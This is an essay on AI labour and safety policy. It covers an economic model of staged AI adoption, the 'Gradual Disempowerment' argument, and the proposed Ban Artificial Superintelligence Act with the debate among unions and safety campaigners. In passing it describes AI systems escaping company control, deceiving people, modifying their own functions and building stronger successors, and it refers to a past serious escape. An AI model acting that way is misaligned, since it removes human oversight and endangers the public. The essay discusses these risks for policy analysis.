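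Suppose the damage in a sector would be three times the value of what the new technology produces, and that the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 20 years, switching would gain about $13 a year for every $100 of output. The chance that a disaster would strike that year and leave the sector stuck is only about 0.2%, but the loss would be worth about $21,000 because it would continue indefinitely and grow as the technology improved. The expected loss of about $44 exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. On these figures, it should switch after about 35 years.

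Acemoglu and Lensman find that it would take about 40 years before every sector should have switched to the new technology. If the technology improved by 3.8% a year, it would take almost 60, because in their model a more capable technology also does more damage if it proves harmful. The safest sectors would then switch after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous ones would wait much longer.

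The years are not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They also assume the two technologies start out equally good, so nobody would gain much by switching in the first few years.

Companies in the model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A company in the example sector that expected to bear a third of it would switch after about 18 years instead of 35. A tax equal to the damage the company ignores would correct this. After 20 years, the tax would be about $34 for every $100 of output under the old technology, and would eventually fall towards zero if no harm appeared. Governments may not know enough to set a different tax for every sector, so the paper also considers a simpler rule that bans the technology in the most dangerous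 sectors until a fixed date and lets the others use it.

The model fits job displacement fairly well. An employer that replaces its clerks doesn't pay most of the cost of their unemployment, and governments can watch one industry before they allow AI into another. Some of the harm is also hard to undo, because people who spend years out of work lose skills and contacts. But the model adds up gains and losses for the whole economy, so it can't show whether displaced workers should bear the losses.

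The argument for slow adoption fits existential risk less well. In the model, slow adoption limits the damage because only sectors that have adopted AI suffer it. But a system that escaped from an AI company could harm people whose hospitals and banks had never used AI. Governments would also learn little about a much stronger system from twenty years of using weaker ones without serious harm. In a footnote, Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that weighing damage against output at a constant rate may not make sense for existential risk. To apply their reasoning to extinction, governments would have to slow the development of AI as well as its use.

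### How job loss could lead to loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that job displacement could itself become an existential risk, even if no AI system rebels or escapes. The argument extends the theory that ordinary people have political influence partly because governments and employers need their work.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and culture serve people fairly well because people can steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to keep them running. Companies need staff, who can quit, and armies need soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI takes over this work, that dependence disappears and deliberate control becomes harder too.

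Each step may look sensible at the time. A bank might let AI approve small loans, then large ones, and eventually choose its strategy. Its directors could still overrule the AI, but a bank that often did so would lose business to rivals that didn't. As people lost influence in one area, they would also lose more of it in others. Companies that earned their money from AI could lobby for laws that suited them, and AI-written news and entertainment could persuade people to accept those laws. Eventually people might lose their influence permanently, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe.

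If this argument is right, an automation tax and worker consultation would help protect against existential risk as well as job loss, because both would slow the decline in people's economic importance. Safety tests would help less, since every system the bank used could pass them. The paper suggests measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing income from AI to support human participation in the economy. A basic income alone wouldn't preserve people's influence.

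One objection is that truly obedient AI would help people keep control. Voters could ask it to find laws that were weakening their influence, and shareholders could ask it whether their company still served them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even if everyone sees the problem, a company or country that held back alone would fall behind its competitors. That makes coordination difficult but not impossible, since countries have agreed to limit weapons that each would have liked to keep.

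People can keep power without being economically useful, as pensioners do. Even if most people lost their influence, the owners of AI might keep theirs. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it would be concentrated power rather than humanity's loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could eventually lose control, which is the most speculative part of the argument.

The timing is uncertain too. AI that could replace nearly all workers might also be able to escape control suddenly, before the gradual process had gone far. The paper describes a chain of plausible steps but gives no data on how likely they are. It gives safety campaigners a good reason to take an interest in labour policy, but it doesn't show that protecting jobs would be enough to keep people safe.

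### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The two introduced the bill on 23 September. Its main provisions are:

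- Nobody could build or deploy superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines this as a system that beats people at most mental tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.
- Nobody could develop, fund, possess or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
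- Companies would have to pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
- After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before releasing a system.
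- People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty".
- The US government would pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

The two parts of the definition correspond roughly to the two fears. A system that could destroy humanity is an existential risk, and one that outperforms people at most mental tasks could take most office jobs even if it always followed instructions. The bill would therefore protect some workers even though it has no rule about employment.

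It would have protected more of them under Sanders and Casar's first summary, which also covered AI that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks. An employer who wants to replace an accountant needs only software that is about as good as she is and cheaper.

### How the sponsors combine jobs, power and survival

When Sanders and Casar announced the ban, their main concerns were human survival and concentrated power. They warned about AI that people can't control and said a handful of "oligarchs" shouldn't decide humanity's future. They didn't mention jobs in the announcement, although both men often do. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) describes them as leading voices on the left about mass job loss. It quotes an earlier interview in which Casar urged Democrats to become "AI populists" and said AI was making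 "millions of Americans poorer, less safe and less free".

An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez linked these concerns more closely. It would stop data centre construction until Congress passed laws that, Gizmodo reports, would have to require government approval of AI systems before release, prevent job displacement and share AI's economic gains with the public. PC Gamer quotes Sanders as saying that AI would affect the economy, democracy and "even our very survival". In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office supported the bill by citing a 2023 letter in which scientists and industry leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development.

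He has also proposed ways to share the money. In June he introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Some of Sanders's claims about jobs go well beyond most forecasts. In a Senate speech published by GovInfo, he cited his own committee report, which found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. That is about six in ten US jobs, while an economist at Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers. "Could replace" is a weaker claim than "will replace", but many listeners would miss the difference.

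### What critics say about the ban

Some critics think the ban would cover far more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first precursor trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. The bill could also punish people who broke the law recklessly rather than on purpose.

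If that reading is correct, the bill would protect many more jobs than its title suggests, because employers would lose their most capable models. It would also take useful tools away from doctors and programmers who don't feel threatened by them. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but a ban on today's leading models might delay some of those breakthroughs.

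Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, supports a new AI agency and might support a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone because he expects it would leave the country behind. He adds that tests of AI's abilities are hard to design, so an authoritarian government could manipulate the rules. He also thinks the bill focuses too much on hypothetical dangers and neglects current ones, a complaint many labour advocates would share.

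Marcus prefers a rule that would let companies build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that people could control them. This rule might reduce existential risk as well as a ban would, if the authority were competent and honest. It would protect jobs much less than a ban, since a company could prove that its system was under control and then sell it to replace accountants.

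Even some groups that worry about superintelligence did not fully support the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but asked for a "more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but Trump opposes such limits and could veto the bill.

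### Which unions have joined the campaigners

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), the best-known call for a ban, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its introduction listed "human economic obsolescence" among the concerns, along with loss of freedom and possible extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, has counted 134,015 signatures.

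The signatories were unusually varied. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, describes AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. Although the statement was about economic obsolescence, unions weren't prominent among its signatories.

Unions were much more visible five months later. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping people in charge of AI, displays the logos of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute. It also displays those of groups that campaign on existential risk, such as ControlAI and Pause AI, and of the Seismic Foundation, whose researchers found that messages about jobs beat messages about extinction. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes the signatories as a coalition of conservatives, progressives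 and civil society groups.

The declaration may have suited unions better because it treats replacing workers and concentrating power as parts of one problem. The Future of Life Institute's description begins with companies that replace people "in ever more roles". Signing the declaration also required little of a union, so the logos show that unions and safety campaigners will appear together, but not that they would support each other's bills.

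The teachers' union has gone furthest on existential risk. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said that warnings of AI agents wiping out humanity were no longer science fiction and that safety must be the priority, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

*Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a press conference at which Weingarten and the heads of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the National Education Association joined Sanders and called AI a workers' issue. When the bill to ban superintelligence came out, the supporters Cappelletti quoted were employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, a Google DeepMind software engineer, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe.

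### Doubts among labour advocates

Many American unions aren't trying to stop AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many see reasons to support the industry despite predictions of widespread job losses. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from ordinary workers. The building trades could lose data centre work if a pause on advanced AI made companies cancel construction.

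Other labour advocates suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Employers who hear that AI may soon outthink humanity could conclude that it can do simpler work, such as handling customer complaints. Mills Rodrigo notes that AI executives predict mass job loss alongside cures for cancer and human extinction, and that employers already use AI to justify cutting labour costs, whether or not it can do the work.

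Some critics of the AI industry strongly distrust AI safety advocates. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, two such critics called the advocates "grifters". They complained that leading Democrats were moving closer to safety advocates and technology companies just after voters had rejected data centres.

Sacchi and Buzzelli make the complaint more carefully. They accept that loss of control is a profound risk, but consider the AI companies' safety agenda narrow because it concentrates on keeping systems under human oversight. A company could achieve everything on that agenda and still sell AI that helps armies choose targets or moves income from workers to shareholders.

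This is a good objection to letting AI companies define safety, but it doesn't apply to every safety campaigner. A bill that would imprison executives and shut down their companies doesn't serve as marketing for them. Experiments have also found that headlines about catastrophe don't make people less concerned about present harms. Labour advocates have better reason to worry about the bargain, since unions could use up their influence on a ban that doesn't cover today's workplace software.

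### Doubts among safety campaigners

Safety campaigners have the opposite worry, that rules written to protect jobs would miss the most dangerous systems. An AI company might use its most capable model only for its own research. That model wouldn't take a bookkeeper's job, and a bank's works council would have no right to discuss it. Yet it could be the system most likely to escape or to build a more powerful successor.

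Support based on jobs could also fade, since Sacchi and Buzzelli found that people want looser rules when AI creates new work. If unemployment stays near 4%, people who wanted limits to protect jobs may lose interest even as AI systems become more dangerous. Concern about extinction could fade too if a few years pass without another serious escape. Since the two concerns may rise and fall at different times, a coalition that relies on both might last longer than one that relies on only one.

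Another difficulty is that labour policies can drive away conservatives. Steve Bannon signed the October 2025 statement, and Cappelletti reports that Sanders attended a September conference on AI alongside Republicans including Bannon. A Republican who would vote to ban superintelligence may still oppose a tax on automation.

Putting both sets of demands into one bill can lose votes unless each side is willing to vote for the other's policy. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 45 support a safety law and 40 support an automation tax, including 30 who support both. A combined bill would get 30 votes if members insisted on agreeing with every part. But if each group accepted the other's policy in return for its own, the bill would get 55 votes and pass.

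In November, Casar suggested a narrower ban that would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Reason reports that he called this "skinny bill" an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes. It would target the systems safety campaigners fear most but leave employers free to replace workers with the AI they already have. Unions would have little reason to fight for it unless its supporters also promised to vote for something like longer unemployment benefits.
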